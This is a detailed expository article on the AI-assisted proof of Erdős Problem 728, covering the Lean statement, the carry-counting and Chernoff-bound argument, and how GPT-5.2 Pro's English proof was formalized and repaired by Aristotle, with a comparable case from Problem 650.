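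The statement also mixes natural and real numbers. In `ε * n < a`, Lean converts n and a to real numbers before comparing them, which doesn't change their values. Converting the factorials too would have made the divisibility condition true for every triple, because any nonzero real number divides any other. For example, 576 divides 1440 in the real numbers because 1440/576 = 2.5 is a real number. The factorial of a natural number is a natural number in Lean, so the condition here has its usual meaning.

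The types of ε, C and C′ matter just as much. If ε were a natural number, "for all sufficiently small ε > 0" would cover no cases, because no natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the statement would be vacuously true. If C and C′ were natural numbers, every window would be at least 1 wide and would contain a solution with n = 3. The annotation `(0 : ℝ)` prevents this by making C a real number. The same annotation appears in other entries in the Hugging Face copy of the collection, including the one for Problem 1.

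### Comparison with Theorem 1 of the write-up

The main theorem of Sothanaphan's write-up, Theorem 1, looks rather different from the Lean statement. In its revised form, it states that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition, have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and have both a and b between εn and (1−ε)n.

Theorem 1 implies the Lean statement. For any ε below 1/2, applying the theorem to a slightly larger value that is also below 1/2 gives infinitely many triples with a and b strictly greater than εn, as the Lean version requires. Only one such triple is needed. Since this works for every ε below 1/2, the unspecified threshold δ can be 1/2.

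The Lean statement implies Theorem 1 only for small ε. The interval-splitting argument gives infinitely many triples and the window gives the upper bounds, but both work only when ε is below δ, and the statement allows δ to be tiny. Lean's acceptance of `erdos_728` therefore does not by itself prove that there are solutions with a and b both above 0.49n.

That information comes from the construction inside the proof, where n is even, b = n/2 and a = n/2 + k. Here b is at least εn for every ε up to 1/2. The bound a ≤ (1−ε)n holds when k is at most (1/2−ε)n, which is true for large n because k is only about a constant times log n. For ε = 0.49 and a gap below 101 log n, n above about 118,000 is enough. Sothanaphan describes Alexeev's file as containing a complete formal proof of the main theorem. If `erdos_728_fc` has the same form as the entry in Formal Conjectures, this slightly overstates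 what the file proves, because the last step from the Lean theorem to Theorem 1, though easy, depends for larger ε on details that the Lean statement leaves out.

In an early version of the write-up, the statement of Theorem 1 was too weak. It included the two-sided window but no lower bounds on a and b. Sothanaphan noted there that the construction puts both numbers extremely close to n/2 and that the theorem recorded only the size of the gap. Without lower bounds, the theorem has a one-line proof. Let a = n and let b be any whole number between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Both sides of the divisibility condition are then n!·b!, and this works for every sufficiently large n. The proof in the write-up established much more than this, so only the statement needed correcting. By the version of 15 January, Sothanaphan had added the condition on ε to the abstract, along with the bounds on a and b.

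## The proof and its counterpart in the Lean file

The January proof looks for solutions in the symmetric family

n = 2m, b = m, a = m+k,

where k is the gap. Once k is fixed, the search for three numbers becomes a search for one number m. The proof in Alexeev's simplified Lean file establishes by counting that a suitable m exists. In any sufficiently long range, the values of m that might fail are too few to fill the range. The steps below follow Sothanaphan's English account of that file.

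### From factorials to binomial coefficients

For this family, the divisibility condition is

(m+k)!·m! ∣ (2m)!·k!.

Let C(N, r) stand for the binomial coefficient N!/(r!·(N−r)!). (It has nothing to do with the constants C and C′ of the window.) Then C(2m, m) = (2m)!/(m!·m!) and C(m+k, k) = (m+k)!/(m!·k!). If we divide the first by the second, one m! cancels:

C(2m, m) / C(m+k, k) = (2m)!·k! / ((m+k)!·m!).

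The right-hand side is a whole number exactly when the divisibility condition holds. So the task is to find an m for which C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m).

With k = 2, the divisibility condition holds for m = 3 but fails for m = 4. If m = 3, the triple is a = 5, b = 3, n = 6, and C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20. If m = 4, the triple is a = 6, b = 4, n = 8, and C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70.

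### One inequality for each prime

The p-adic valuation of a number is the exponent of the prime p in its factorization. One whole number divides another exactly when no prime has a larger valuation in the first than in the second. For example, 10 = 2·5 divides 20 = 2²·5. But 15 = 3·5 does not divide 70 = 2·5·7, because 70 has no factor of 3, so m = 4 fails only at the prime 3.

In general, m works if, for every prime p, the exponent of p in C(m+k, k) is at most the exponent of p in C(2m, m). Factorizing these binomial coefficients directly would be laborious when k is in the hundreds of thousands, but Kummer's theorem gives the exponents without doing so.

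### Kummer's theorem

The exponent of p in C(N, r) is the number of carries when adding r and N−r in base p. For C(2m, m), both numbers are m, so the exponent is the number of carries when adding m to itself.

The theorem follows from Legendre's formula. For a general prime p, that formula implies that p−1 times the exponent of p in N! equals N − s(N), where s(N) is now the sum of the digits of N in base p. In C(2m, m) = (2m)!/(m!·m!), the terms 2m and m+m cancel, so p−1 times the exponent of p is 2s(m) − s(2m). When we add m to itself in base p, the columns sum to 2s(m) before any carrying. Each carry takes p away from one column and adds 1 to the next, so it lowers the total by p−1. After all the carries the total is s(2m), so the number of carries equals the exponent of p.

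The table shows the additions for the two small cases.

| | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| C(m+2, 2) | 10 = 2·5 | 15 = 3·5 |
| C(2m, m) | 20 = 2²·5 | 70 = 2·5·7 |
| Base 2 | 11 + 11 = 110, two carries | 100 + 100 = 1000, one carry |
| Base 3 | 10 + 10 = 20, no carries | 11 + 11 = 22, no carries |
| Base 5 | 3 + 3 = 11, one carry | 4 + 4 = 13, one carry |
| Base 7 | 3 + 3 = 6, no carries | 4 + 4 = 11, one carry |

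In binary, 3 is 11. When we add 3 to itself, the right-hand column gives 1+1 = 2, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column gives 1+1+1 = 3, so we write 1 and carry 1. The two carries correspond to the two factors of 2 in C(6,3) = 20. In base 3, 4 is also written 11, but adding it to itself produces no carries because 2 is a valid digit, so C(8,4) = 70 has no factor of 3.

### The interval bound

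The other binomial coefficient, C(m+k, k), can be written as

(m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) / k!.

Let V be the largest exponent of p in any one of the numbers m+1, …, m+k. The interval bound (Lemma 4 in Sothanaphan's numbering) is that the exponent of p in C(m+k, k) is at most V.

To prove it, count the factors of p in the product m+1, …, m+k by counting multiples of p, then of p², then of p³, and so on. Among k consecutive numbers, at most ⌊k/pʲ⌋ + 1 are multiples of pʲ. There are none at all once j is greater than V. The total is therefore at most

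⌊k/p⌋ + ⌊k/p²⌋ + … + ⌊k/pⱽ⌋ + V.

By Legendre's formula, the terms before the final V sum to at most the exponent of p in k!. Dividing by k! subtracts that exponent, leaving at most V.

This is the step that needs k!, which GPT-5.2 Pro's first argument had thrown away. After the division, m only has to match its worst single neighbour, and the sufficient condition becomes

V ≤ the number of carries when m is doubled in base p, for every prime p.

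For m = 3 and k = 2, the neighbours are 4 and 5. The prime 2 has V = 2 and two carries, and the prime 5 has V = 1 and one carry, so the condition holds. For m = 4 and the same k, the neighbours are 5 and 6. The prime 3 has V = 1 because it divides 6, but it has no carries, so the condition fails.

The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. For example, when m = 6 and k = 2, the neighbours are 7 and 8, so V = 3 for the prime 2. Doubling 6, which is 110 in binary, produces only two carries, so the condition fails, yet C(8, 2) = 28 divides C(12, 6) = 924. The proof doesn't need such cases because a typical large m has many more carries than the condition requires.

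### Primes above 2k

For primes larger than 2k, the condition holds for every m. If V is zero there is nothing to prove, so suppose that V = J ≥ 1. Then pᴶ divides m+i for some i between 1 and k, so the last J digits of m in base p are the digits of pᴶ − i. The final digit is p−i and the J−1 digits before it are all p−1. Because i is at most k, and k is less than p/2, all these digits are greater than p/2. Doubling m therefore produces a carry in each of the last J columns.

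For example, let k = 2, p = 5 and m = 23. Then m + 2 = 25 = 5², so V = 2. The number 23 is written as 43 in base 5, and both digits are greater than 2.5. Adding 43 + 43 = 141 in base 5 produces two carries, as required.

With k = 2, this argument covers every prime p ≥ 5, so only 2 and 3 need checking. It fails for m = 4 at the prime 3 because i = 2 is not less than p/2. The last base-3 digit of m is p−i = 1, which is too small to produce a carry.

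### Primes up to 2k

The smaller primes can fail, so m must be chosen carefully. Fix a constant c, which determines where the gap falls in the window. Choose a large number M, set k = ⌊c log M⌋, and consider the M+1 whole numbers from M to 2M as candidates for m.

A base-p digit is *large* if it is at least p/2. A large digit always carries when doubled, with or without an incoming carry, so doubling m produces at least as many carries as m has large digits. It can produce more. For example, 5 is written 12 in base 3, and only the 2 is large, but its carry makes the next column 1+1+1 = 3, which also carries.

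A random base-p digit is large with probability 1/2 when p = 2 and (p−1)/(2p) when p is odd. For odd p, this probability is 1/3 at p = 3 and 2/5 at p = 5, and it approaches 1/2 as p grows. A number near M has about log M/log p digits in base p. The largest base that matters is about 2k, or around 2c log M, so log p is at most about log log M. A typical m should therefore have many large digits in every base that matters.

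The proof uses the last L digits of m, where L is 0.9·log M/log p rounded down. It writes μ for the expected number of large digits among them, and it asks two things of m for each prime p up to 2k:

- At least μ/2 of the last L digits are large.
- V is less than J + t, where J = ⌊log k/log p⌋ and t is 10·log log M rounded up.

V is always at least J, because k consecutive numbers must include a multiple of pᴶ whenever pᴶ is at most k. The extra t allows for the chance that one of those numbers is divisible by a higher power of p.

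When M is large enough, μ/2 is greater than J + t for every prime up to 2k, because μ/2 is at least about 0.15·log M/log(2c log M), whereas J and t grow no faster than a multiple of log log M. An m that meets both requirements then has at least μ/2 carries and a V below μ/2, so it satisfies the condition for that prime.

For the window from 100 log n to 101 log n, with c = 100.5 and M = 10²⁵⁰⁰, k is 578,524 and the relevant primes go up to about 1.16 million. Even for the largest of these primes, L is 371, so about 185 large digits are likely, and the proof needs 93. For the same prime, J is 0 and t is 87. The margin is narrow, and the inequality fails for an M with 2,000 digits. So the proof works for this window only when n has well over 2,000 digits.

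### Why high prime powers need attention

The limit on V is necessary because a high power of p close to m can make m fail even when it has plenty of carries. For example, let k = 14 and m = 1,048,562. This k is about 1.01 times log m, the kind of gap the problem concerns, and m + 14 = 1,048,576 = 2²⁰.

In binary, m is sixteen 1s followed by 0010. It has seventeen 1s, so doubling it produces seventeen carries, far more than the ten or so for a typical number of this size. But adding 14 to m produces nineteen carries, so C(m+14, 14) has nineteen factors of 2. C(2m, m) has only seventeen, so C(m+14, 14) does not divide it.

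Sothanaphan calls such an event a spike. Spikes are rare because, for each i, pᴶ⁺ᵗ divides m+i only if m leaves one particular remainder on division by pᴶ⁺ᵗ. There are k choices of i, so at most k of the pᴶ⁺ᵗ possible remainders allow a spike. In the example with M = 10²⁵⁰⁰ and p = 2, J is 19, and a spike means that one of the k numbers after m is a multiple of 2¹⁰⁶. The chance of this is less than one in 10²⁶.

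### The Chernoff bound

It remains to show that few candidates have an unusually small number of large digits. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff’s Bound with Applications*, describes Chernoff's bound as an estimate of the probability that a sum of independent random quantities strays from its expected value. The version that the proof uses concerns L independent trials, each with probability q of success. If X is the number of successes and μ = Lq is its expected value, then

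P(X ≤ μ/2) ≤ e^(−μ/8).

For 160 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads μ is 80, and the chance of at most 40 heads is below e⁻¹⁰, which is about 1 in 22,000.

The short proof of this inequality uses 2⁻ˣ, which is large when X is small. Each trial multiplies 2⁻ˣ by 1/2 with probability q and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so on average a trial multiplies it by 1 − q/2. Since the trials are independent, the average of 2⁻ˣ is (1 − q/2)ᴸ, which is at most e^(−μ/2).

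If X is at most μ/2, then 2⁻ˣ is at least 2^(−μ/2). A positive quantity with a small average cannot often be big. More precisely, the probability that it reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level (Markov's inequality). So the probability that X is at most μ/2 is no more than

e^(−μ/2) · 2^(μ/2) = e^(−μ(1 − log 2)/2) ≈ e^(−0.153μ),

which is smaller than e^(−μ/8).

Here the trials are the last L digits of m, and a success is a large digit. The L digits of a number chosen uniformly from 0 to pᴸ−1 are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value. The proportion of these numbers with at most μ/2 large digits is therefore at most e^(−μ/8).

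The candidates are the numbers from M to 2M, however, and not a complete run from 0 to pᴸ−1. Each remainder on division by Q appears once in every Q consecutive numbers, so it appears at most (M+1)/Q + 2 times among the candidates. This estimate is useful only if Q is much smaller than M. Otherwise the "+2" matters more than the main term. The factor 0.9 in the definition of L keeps pᴸ at or below M^0.9, and the number of candidates with too few large digits is then at most

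(M+1)·e^(−μ/8) + 2M^0.9.

### Counting the bad candidates

A candidate is bad if, for at least one prime up to 2k, it has too few large digits or a spike. One candidate may be bad for several reasons, so adding up the number of candidates that are bad for each reason gives an upper bound on the total, called the union bound.

There are at most 2k primes to consider. The candidates with too few large digits number at most

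(M+1)·2k·e^(−μ/8) + 4k·M^0.9,

where μ takes its smallest value over those primes. Since μ grows at least as fast as a multiple of log M/log log M, the exponential factor shrinks faster than k grows. The candidates with spikes number at most

(M+1)·2k·2^(1−t) + 4k².

The allowance t is 10·log log M, so 2⁻ᵗ is at most (log M)^(−6.9). Since 2k is about 2c log M, the product 2k·2⁻ᵗ is at most about 2c(log M)^(−5.9), which tends to 0 as M grows. The terms 4k·M^0.9 and 4k² are also negligible compared with M.

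For large enough M, each of the two totals is less than a third of M+1, so at least a third of the candidates are good for all primes up to 2k at once. Every candidate meets the condition for primes above 2k, so each good m gives a solution.

Since n = 2m lies between 2M and 4M, log n exceeds log M by at most log 4, or about 1.39, so the ratio of k to log n approaches c as M grows. If c lies strictly between C and C′, the gap k therefore lies between C log n and C′ log n, as required, once M is large enough. Repeating the argument for larger and larger M produces infinitely many solutions.

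The proof uses a union bound, which adds up the failures for each prime regardless of how they overlap. It therefore doesn't need the digits of m in different bases to be independent, which would be very hard to prove, for example, for bases 2 and 3. The union bound works only because numbers with many carries are common.

Numbers with few carries are much harder to find. Sothanaphan contrasts the proof with work by Ernie Croot, Hamed Mousavi and Maxie Schmidt, and by Bloom and Croot, on numbers whose doubling produces few carries in several bases. A conjecture of Graham about C(2n, n) and the primes 3, 5 and 7 motivates this work. A random number usually has many carries in each of these bases, so adding up small probabilities of failure can't show that numbers with few carries exist.

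### Why there is no explicit triple

The proof shows that at least one candidate in the range is not bad, but it doesn't identify one. It also requires M to be "sufficiently large" without specifying how large, so it doesn't give specific values of a, b and n for the window from 100 log n to 101 log n.

An explicit triple would not be hard to find, though. With c = 100.5 and M = 10²⁵⁰⁰, there are roughly 90,000 primes up to 2k. The Chernoff bound gives a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ for each prime, and spikes and rounding add almost nothing, so by these estimates fewer than one candidate in 100,000 is bad. Someone could pick a random number between M and 2M and have a computer count carries for each prime. The first attempt would almost certainly succeed and give a triple of numbers with about 2,500 digits each.

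The formal statement is existential (`∃ a b n`), so Lean accepts a proof that gives no explicit example. It is enough to show that the bad candidates are too few to include every candidate, which means at least one good candidate exists.

### The same steps in Lean

Sothanaphan matches the fourteen lemmas of the English proof with parts of `Erdos728b.lean`. The table below adds a description of each step.

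| Step | Write-up | Lean file |
|---|---|---|
| Pass from factorials to binomial coefficients | Lemma 1 | rewriting inside `good_triples` and `erdos_728_fc` |
| Reduce to one inequality per prime | Lemma 2 | `lemma_val_reduction` |
| Kummer's theorem | Lemma 3 | `padicValNat_choose`, from Mathlib |
| Interval bound | Lemma 4 | `lemma_N_pj_le_ceil` and `lemma_W_eq_sum_N_pj`, combined within `lemma_small_primes_good` |
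| Primes above 2k | Lemma 5 | `lemma_p_gt_2k`, using `lemma_forced_carries_largep` |
| Large digits force carries | Lemma 6 | `lemma_forced_carries_smallp` |
| μ/2 exceeds J + t | Lemma 7 | `lemma_threshold_weak_uniform`, using `lemma_threshold_reduction` |
| Count candidates by remainder | Lemma 8 | `lemma_residue_interval` |
| The same count as a proportion | Lemma 9 | `lemma_mod_uniform`, using `lemma_Q_p_bound` |
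| Chernoff bound | Lemma 10 | `lemma_chernoff_inequality` and `lemma_chernoff_binomial` |
| Few candidates lack large digits | Lemma 11 | `lemma_bad_carries_bound` and lemmas that sum over primes |
| Few candidates have spikes | Lemma 12 | `lemma_spike_count_bound` and `lemma_sum_bad_spikes_le_bound` |
| Bad candidates do not fill the range | Lemma 13 | inside `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |
| A good m exists | Lemma 14 | `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |

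The final theorem, `erdos_728_fc`, then uses `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` to produce the triple. The suffix `any_c` presumably refers to the freedom to choose c, which the forum's reading of the problem required.

The only line in the table that comes ready-made from the library is Kummer's theorem. The page Mathlib's *p-adic Valuation* gives it in a form that avoids talking about columns. The last i digits of m form the number m mod pⁱ, the remainder when pⁱ divides m. Doubling m produces a carry out of the i-th column exactly when

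pⁱ ≤ 2·(m mod pⁱ),

and the theorem counts the values of i for which this happens. For m = 3 and p = 2, the remainders for i = 1 and i = 2 are 1 and 3. Their doubles, 2 and 6, reach 2 and 4 respectively, so there are two carries. For i = 3 the double is still 6, which falls short of 8. For m = 4 and p = 3, the doubles are 2 and 8, and they fall short of 3 and 9.

This form suits Lean because remainders and inequalities are easy to compute with. However, it requires a separate proof that a large digit satisfies the inequality, which a person doing the addition on paper sees at once. The Lean file has one lemma for this at large primes and another at small primes.

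The same Mathlib page contains Legendre's formula, as `padicValNat_factorial`, and basic rules. One is that the exponent of p in a product is the sum of the exponents in its factors, provided neither factor is zero. Every power of p divides 0, so there is no largest exponent, and Mathlib assigns 0 the exponent 0 by convention. The numbers in this proof are all positive, so an English proof has no reason to mention this condition, but a Lean proof that uses the rule has to establish it.

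### Where the two proofs differ

The clearest difference concerns Lemma 9. Lemma 8 bounds how many candidates leave a remainder in some given set S when Q divides them. Lemma 9 divides that bound by M+1 and simplifies it. If Q is at most M^0.9, the proportion of such candidates is at most

|S|/Q + 2/M^0.1,

where |S| is the number of remainders in S. The Lean file uses this version, and `lemma_Q_p_bound` supplies the condition on Q. Sothanaphan's English proof works from Lemma 8 directly and never uses Lemma 9, which appears in the write-up only because the Lean file relies on it. The mathematical difference is slight. For the candidates with too few large digits, Lemma 8 leads to an error of at most 2M^0.9 candidates, and that is the same error as a proportion of 2/M^0.1.

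Another difference is that the write-up proves the interval bound for every prime, while the Lean file proves it within the lemma about small primes. The bound isn't needed for large primes, because if p is greater than 2k, then p does not divide k!, and at most one of m+1, …, m+k is a multiple of p. The exponent of p in C(m+k, k) is then exactly V.

Sothanaphan handles the Chernoff bound in one line of English by citing the standard inequality and substituting a value. The Lean file proves what it needs from more basic facts. Two supporting lemmas are called `lemma_exp_sum_X_p` and `lemma_markov_exp`, which suggests the usual method of averaging an exponential and then applying Markov's inequality, as in the argument with 2⁻ˣ above.

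Statements about "all large M" also become longer in Lean. The write-up states that log M/log log M is eventually larger than log log M, which experienced readers will accept without a calculation. In Lean, this step takes `lemma_threshold_weak_uniform`, `lemma_threshold_reduction` and further auxiliary bounds. The argument that the bad candidates don't fill the range takes half a page in English and also needs auxiliary lemmas in Lean.

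The English version also contains a small slip. It defines a candidate as bad when *fewer* than μ/2 of its digits are large, then says that the bad candidates are exactly those whose remainders belong to a certain set, which it defines by *at most* μ/2 large digits. A candidate with exactly μ/2 large digits meets the second condition but not the first. The proof still works because it needs only an upper limit on the number of bad candidates, and the larger collection provides one. A mathematician would read past the word "exactly" or correct it in passing, but Lean would require a proof that the two collections are equal, which is impossible whenever some candidate has exactly μ/2 large digits.

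## How Aristotle turned the English argument into Lean

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote its argument for Problem 728 in mathematical English, which Lean can't read, so Barreto gave it to Aristotle. Harmonic's team had described the system in the paper *Aristotle* (October 2025). Earlier that year, Aristotle had achieved a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of its six problems. Outside geometry, Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if Aristotle produces a complete Lean proof with no `sorry`.

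### Searching for a proof

The core of Aristotle is a search program that takes a block of Lean code and tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof. For example, the split between large and small primes in the 728 proof could start as this sketch:

```
by_cases h : 2 * k < p
· sorry  -- primes above 2k
· sorry  -- primes up to 2k
```

The command `by_cases` divides the proof into two cases. Each `sorry` leaves a goal, which is a statement that still needs a proof. A language model reads the goal, the facts available for proving it, and the steps taken so far, then proposes next steps as fragments of Lean code. Lean runs each fragment, which may fail, prove the goal, or replace it with new goals.

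Most possible steps lead nowhere, so the program has to choose which ones to explore. It uses the same language model to estimate how promising each goal is, much as game-playing programs choose which moves to examine. A goal needs only one successful step, but a step succeeds only if the program proves every goal the step creates. The program therefore picks the most promising step and then works on whichever of its goals looks hardest. In the sketch, it would probably start with the small primes. If that case turned out to be impossible to prove, the program would have spent no time on the large primes.

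Aristotle can also try to prove the opposite of a goal, which, if it succeeds, shows that the goal is false and not worth pursuing. Disproofs are also useful in themselves. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Tao's Lean-based textbook on real analysis, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples. It proved all the other exercises it received.

### Planning in English

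The search program can prove many Olympiad and university-level theorems without help. For harder ones, Aristotle first makes a plan:

1. A language model writes an English proof of the theorem.
2. The model reorganizes the proof into a series of short lemmas that build on each other.
3. It writes the statement of each lemma in Lean.
4. Lean checks that the statements are well formed, and the model corrects those that produce error messages.

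The search program then tries to prove the lemmas, and it can use the ones it has proved when it attempts the main theorem.

Harmonic calls this process noisy. The English proof usually has gaps, and some of the Lean statements are still wrong after the corrections. Lean's error messages reveal misspelled names and missing definitions, but not lemmas that are well-formed but false. Failed attempts to prove those lemmas are more informative. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model gets back the list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones, with instructions to consider that the strategy may be wrong or the steps too big. Aristotle can repeat this cycle many times.

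A bad lemma wastes time but can't make the final proof wrong, since Lean checks everything that goes into it. Lean can't check whether the main theorem's formal statement matches the original problem, so for the Olympiad, Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand.

### Training

Harmonic started with a pretrained language model and improved it by expert iteration. The system searches for proofs, the model learns from the nontrivial ones, and the system searches again with the improved model. Lean checks the proofs, so people don't have to grade them. The model also learns from goals that the system disproved, or failed to prove after a lot of work, and so gets better at estimating which goals are promising.

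Training Aristotle requires more Lean statements than people could reasonably write, so Harmonic built a program to translate statements from English. When a statement came with an English proof, an automated judge compared each Lean proof with it, and Harmonic dropped the Lean proofs that didn't match. This training encourages Aristotle to follow an English proof when it has one. But it can still depart from that proof during the search, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the goal.

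After some failed attempts at a problem, Harmonic can also retrain Aristotle's model on those attempts and have it try again. Harmonic did this at the Olympiad, where the model had more than 200 billion parameters.

### Two ways to use it

A user can give Aristotle a theorem in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof and let it find its own argument, as Alexeev had done for Problem 124. The user can also supply an English proof for Aristotle to formalize, and the search model then receives that text as input whenever it proposes a step. Barreto did this for Problem 728.

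An English proof gives Aristotle most of the mathematics that it would have to find itself if it started from only a Lean statement. But when a user supplies only English, Aristotle also has to write the theorem's statement in Lean, and the user then has to check that it states the intended theorem.

Harmonic's paper describes Aristotle as it was in 2025, and Sothanaphan's account of the 728 runs doesn't identify the version Barreto used. Aristotle is closed source, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanMarathon*, a paper about a competing system, so outsiders can judge how it has developed mainly from what users give it and what it returns. Harmonic opened registration for early access in September 2025, and by January 2026 outside users were using Aristotle to formalize English arguments about research problems. In a test published in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave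 it the source files of whole research papers. It worked on them over several turns and returned written reports as well as Lean code.

### The runs of 4 to 6 January

Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a proof when they told it that the problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. Quanta Magazine also reports that Price pasted each solution into a fresh chat, asked the model to check it, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. These were general habits, and Barreto may not have followed all of them for Problem 728.

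Sothanaphan gives the order of events:

| Date | Operator and system | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 4 January | Barreto, GPT-5.2 Pro | Problem 728 | English proof for small C |
| By 4 January | Barreto, Aristotle | Text based on that proof | Lean proof for small C |
| 5 January | Barreto, GPT-5.2 Pro | A question about whether the argument could cover every C | New English proof |
| 5–6 January | Barreto, Aristotle | Text based on the new proof | Lean proof for every C |
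| 6 January | Alexeev, Aristotle | The Lean proof for every C | Simpler Lean proof, `Erdos728b.lean` |

The second formalization took less than two days, and possibly only a few hours.

"Based on" doesn't make clear exactly what Barreto gave Aristotle. He may have pasted in GPT-5.2 Pro's response unchanged or edited it first. It is also unclear whether he supplied a Lean statement of the theorem or left Aristotle to write one. When the result became news, Alexeev's collection of Lean proofs already had the version with the two-sided window, while Formal Conjectures still had an older one, so the final statement probably didn't come ready-made from Formal Conjectures.

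### The errors that Aristotle repaired

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof had minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically, according to The Decoder's summary of Tao's posts. The Decoder doesn't separate the two attempts, so the errors could have been in either. Neither The Decoder nor Sothanaphan describes the errors.

Harmonic gives an example of such a repair from Olympiad Problem 4, which concerned infinite sequences of positive whole numbers. In its English draft, Aristotle noted that one term was smaller than the term before it, and concluded that the sequence was "strictly decreasing" from then on and therefore eventually became constant. Neither conclusion follows. A sequence that starts 5, 3, 7 goes down once and then up, and a strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant, because every term has to be smaller than the last. The argument needed a sequence that never increases, such as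 6, 4, 4, 4, and so on.

In English, one can call all of these sequences "decreasing" and not notice the difference. In Lean, they are three separate statements:

- Some term is smaller than the one before it.
- Every term is smaller than the one before it.
- No term is larger than the one before it.

While formalizing the draft, Aristotle kept its main ideas and filled in the missing logic.

If Aristotle also repaired errors in the 728 proof, "translated" only roughly describes what it did. Lean would reject a faithful translation of an invalid step, so wherever GPT-5.2 Pro made a real mistake, the Lean proof must contain something that GPT-5.2 Pro didn't write. Lean checked Aristotle's version, not the English text that Barreto gave Aristotle.

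This affects who gets credit for the proof, but not whether the theorem is true. If Aristotle only fixed an overlooked special case, GPT-5.2 Pro would still be the author of the argument, but if Aristotle replaced a central step with a new idea, it would be a co-author. "Minor" suggests something closer to an overlooked case, and Tao is well placed to judge. But one can't confirm this from the Lean file alone, because it doesn't record which steps differ from the English argument.

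A commenter who works at Harmonic made a somewhat stronger claim for the process in a Hacker News discussion, *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, posted by cod1r. The commenter wrote that Aristotle has a good chance of translating a correct English proof, called a successful translation "a strong vote of confidence" in the English proof, and believed that this was what had happened with Problem 728. A successful translation is certainly some evidence that the English proof is mostly right. But a system that can repair errors can also succeed when the English proof is wrong, so this evidence gets weaker as the system gets better at repairs.

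### Whose observation it was

The dispute about autonomy was over whether a person had pointed out the discarded factor k! to GPT-5.2 Pro between its two proofs.

It was reasonable to think so, because Barreto and Tao had both noticed the discarded factor themselves. But Barreto replied that he had asked only about larger values of C and "did not need to provide that observation."

His question indicated that the model's first answer wasn't enough and specified what a better answer would have to prove. It also made the original approach impossible, since Erdős's 1968 theorem rules out a large C unless k! is on the right-hand side. It still seems fair to credit the model with the observation, because the question doesn't mention the missing factor or explain how to use it, though a strong mathematician could have worked backwards from the question to the factor.

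Tao's phrase "more or less autonomously" fits these events well. People decided that the first theorem was too weak, asked for a stronger one, and passed the result from one system to the other. As far as the record shows, none of them supplied a step of the proof.

Tao described the result as largely consistent with other recent cases in which AI had solved Erdős problems with existing methods. He did not claim that it was especially original, which is a separate question from how autonomously it was produced.

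### Alexeev's second run

Alexeev gave Aristotle its own Lean proof and had it produce a simpler one. This is much safer than shortening a proof in English, where a cut can remove a necessary step without anyone noticing. Lean rejects a shortened proof that is missing such a step, so as long as the theorem's statement stays the same, nobody has to compare the new proof with the old one to know that it is valid.

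Aristotle's ordinary search already includes some tidying. When a search ends, it looks for steps it can skip and applies Lean's automatic suggestions for cleaner code. It can also replace one argument with another. At the Olympiad, it first proved an upper bound in Problem 5 using calculus, and later replaced that argument with a more direct proof that used a single Lean command for inequalities.

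Sothanaphan calls the result of Alexeev's run "a new proof", which suggests that more than the formatting changed. The run adds another stage at which the argument could have diverged from GPT-5.2 Pro's original, since Aristotle first formalized and repaired the English text and then rewrote the result.

### A replaced map in Problem 650

Two months later, *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) described a similar repair in more detail. The paper solved Erdős Problem 650 with a proof strategy from GPT-5.4 Pro and a formalization by Aristotle. Given m positive whole numbers and an interval twice as long as the largest of them, the problem is to find how many of the numbers can always be matched with different multiples of themselves in the interval. The answer is 2√m rounded up, or m if m is smaller.

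To prove that at least this many matches exist, one takes any collection of the numbers and assigns each a different pair of its multiples, one from each half of the interval. If the collection has u multiples in the lower half and v in the upper half, there are only uv possible pairs, so uv is at least the size of the collection, and therefore u+v is at least twice the square root of that size. A standard theorem about matchings then gives the required number of matches.

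Usually one can assign a number a pair consisting of its largest multiple in the lower half of the interval and the next multiple. The two multiples differ by the number itself, so no two numbers share a pair. But if the interval starts at a multiple of the largest number, the proof reserves the midpoint as that number's match. Other numbers that divide the midpoint then need a different pair.

The counting argument can fail under the simplest choice, which is to give each number its multiples just before and just after the midpoint. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6 and 15, and the interval runs from 0 to 30. The midpoint is 15. Since 3 divides 15, it gets 12 and 18. The number 6 doesn't divide 15, so it gets its multiples on either side, which are also 12 and 18. The counting argument fails here because 3 and 6 have the same pair.

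ChatGPT's draft contained a map that failed because it gave different numbers the same pair. Aristotle's map avoids this by going two multiples away from the midpoint, instead of one, for any number whose double is smaller than the largest number and doesn't divide the midpoint. In the example, 3 gets 9 and 21, while 6 keeps 12 and 18.

Van Doorn and his co-authors found the error in the draft only after Aristotle had finished. This worried and confused them, because Lean had already accepted the proof. They had to translate the Lean code back into English to find out what had happened, and then used Aristotle's map in their paper. The Lean file has 1,116 lines and 42 lemmas, so a changed definition is easy to miss.

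For this repair, Aristotle needed a new definition and a proof that it worked in every case, although the overall strategy was still ChatGPT's. Anyone who had read the draft and heard that "the proof" was verified in Lean would have trusted an argument with a false step. Lean's acceptance of the final proof is therefore weak evidence about how serious the errors in the English draft were.

### Two papers that defeated Aristotle

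Zhang and colleagues tested Aristotle on two research papers to compare it with LeanMarathon, their own system for formalizing whole papers. Both papers present solutions to Erdős problems found with help from AI, and Barreto co-authored both. The researchers gave Aristotle the source text and the theorems to prove, and let it run until it stopped by itself.

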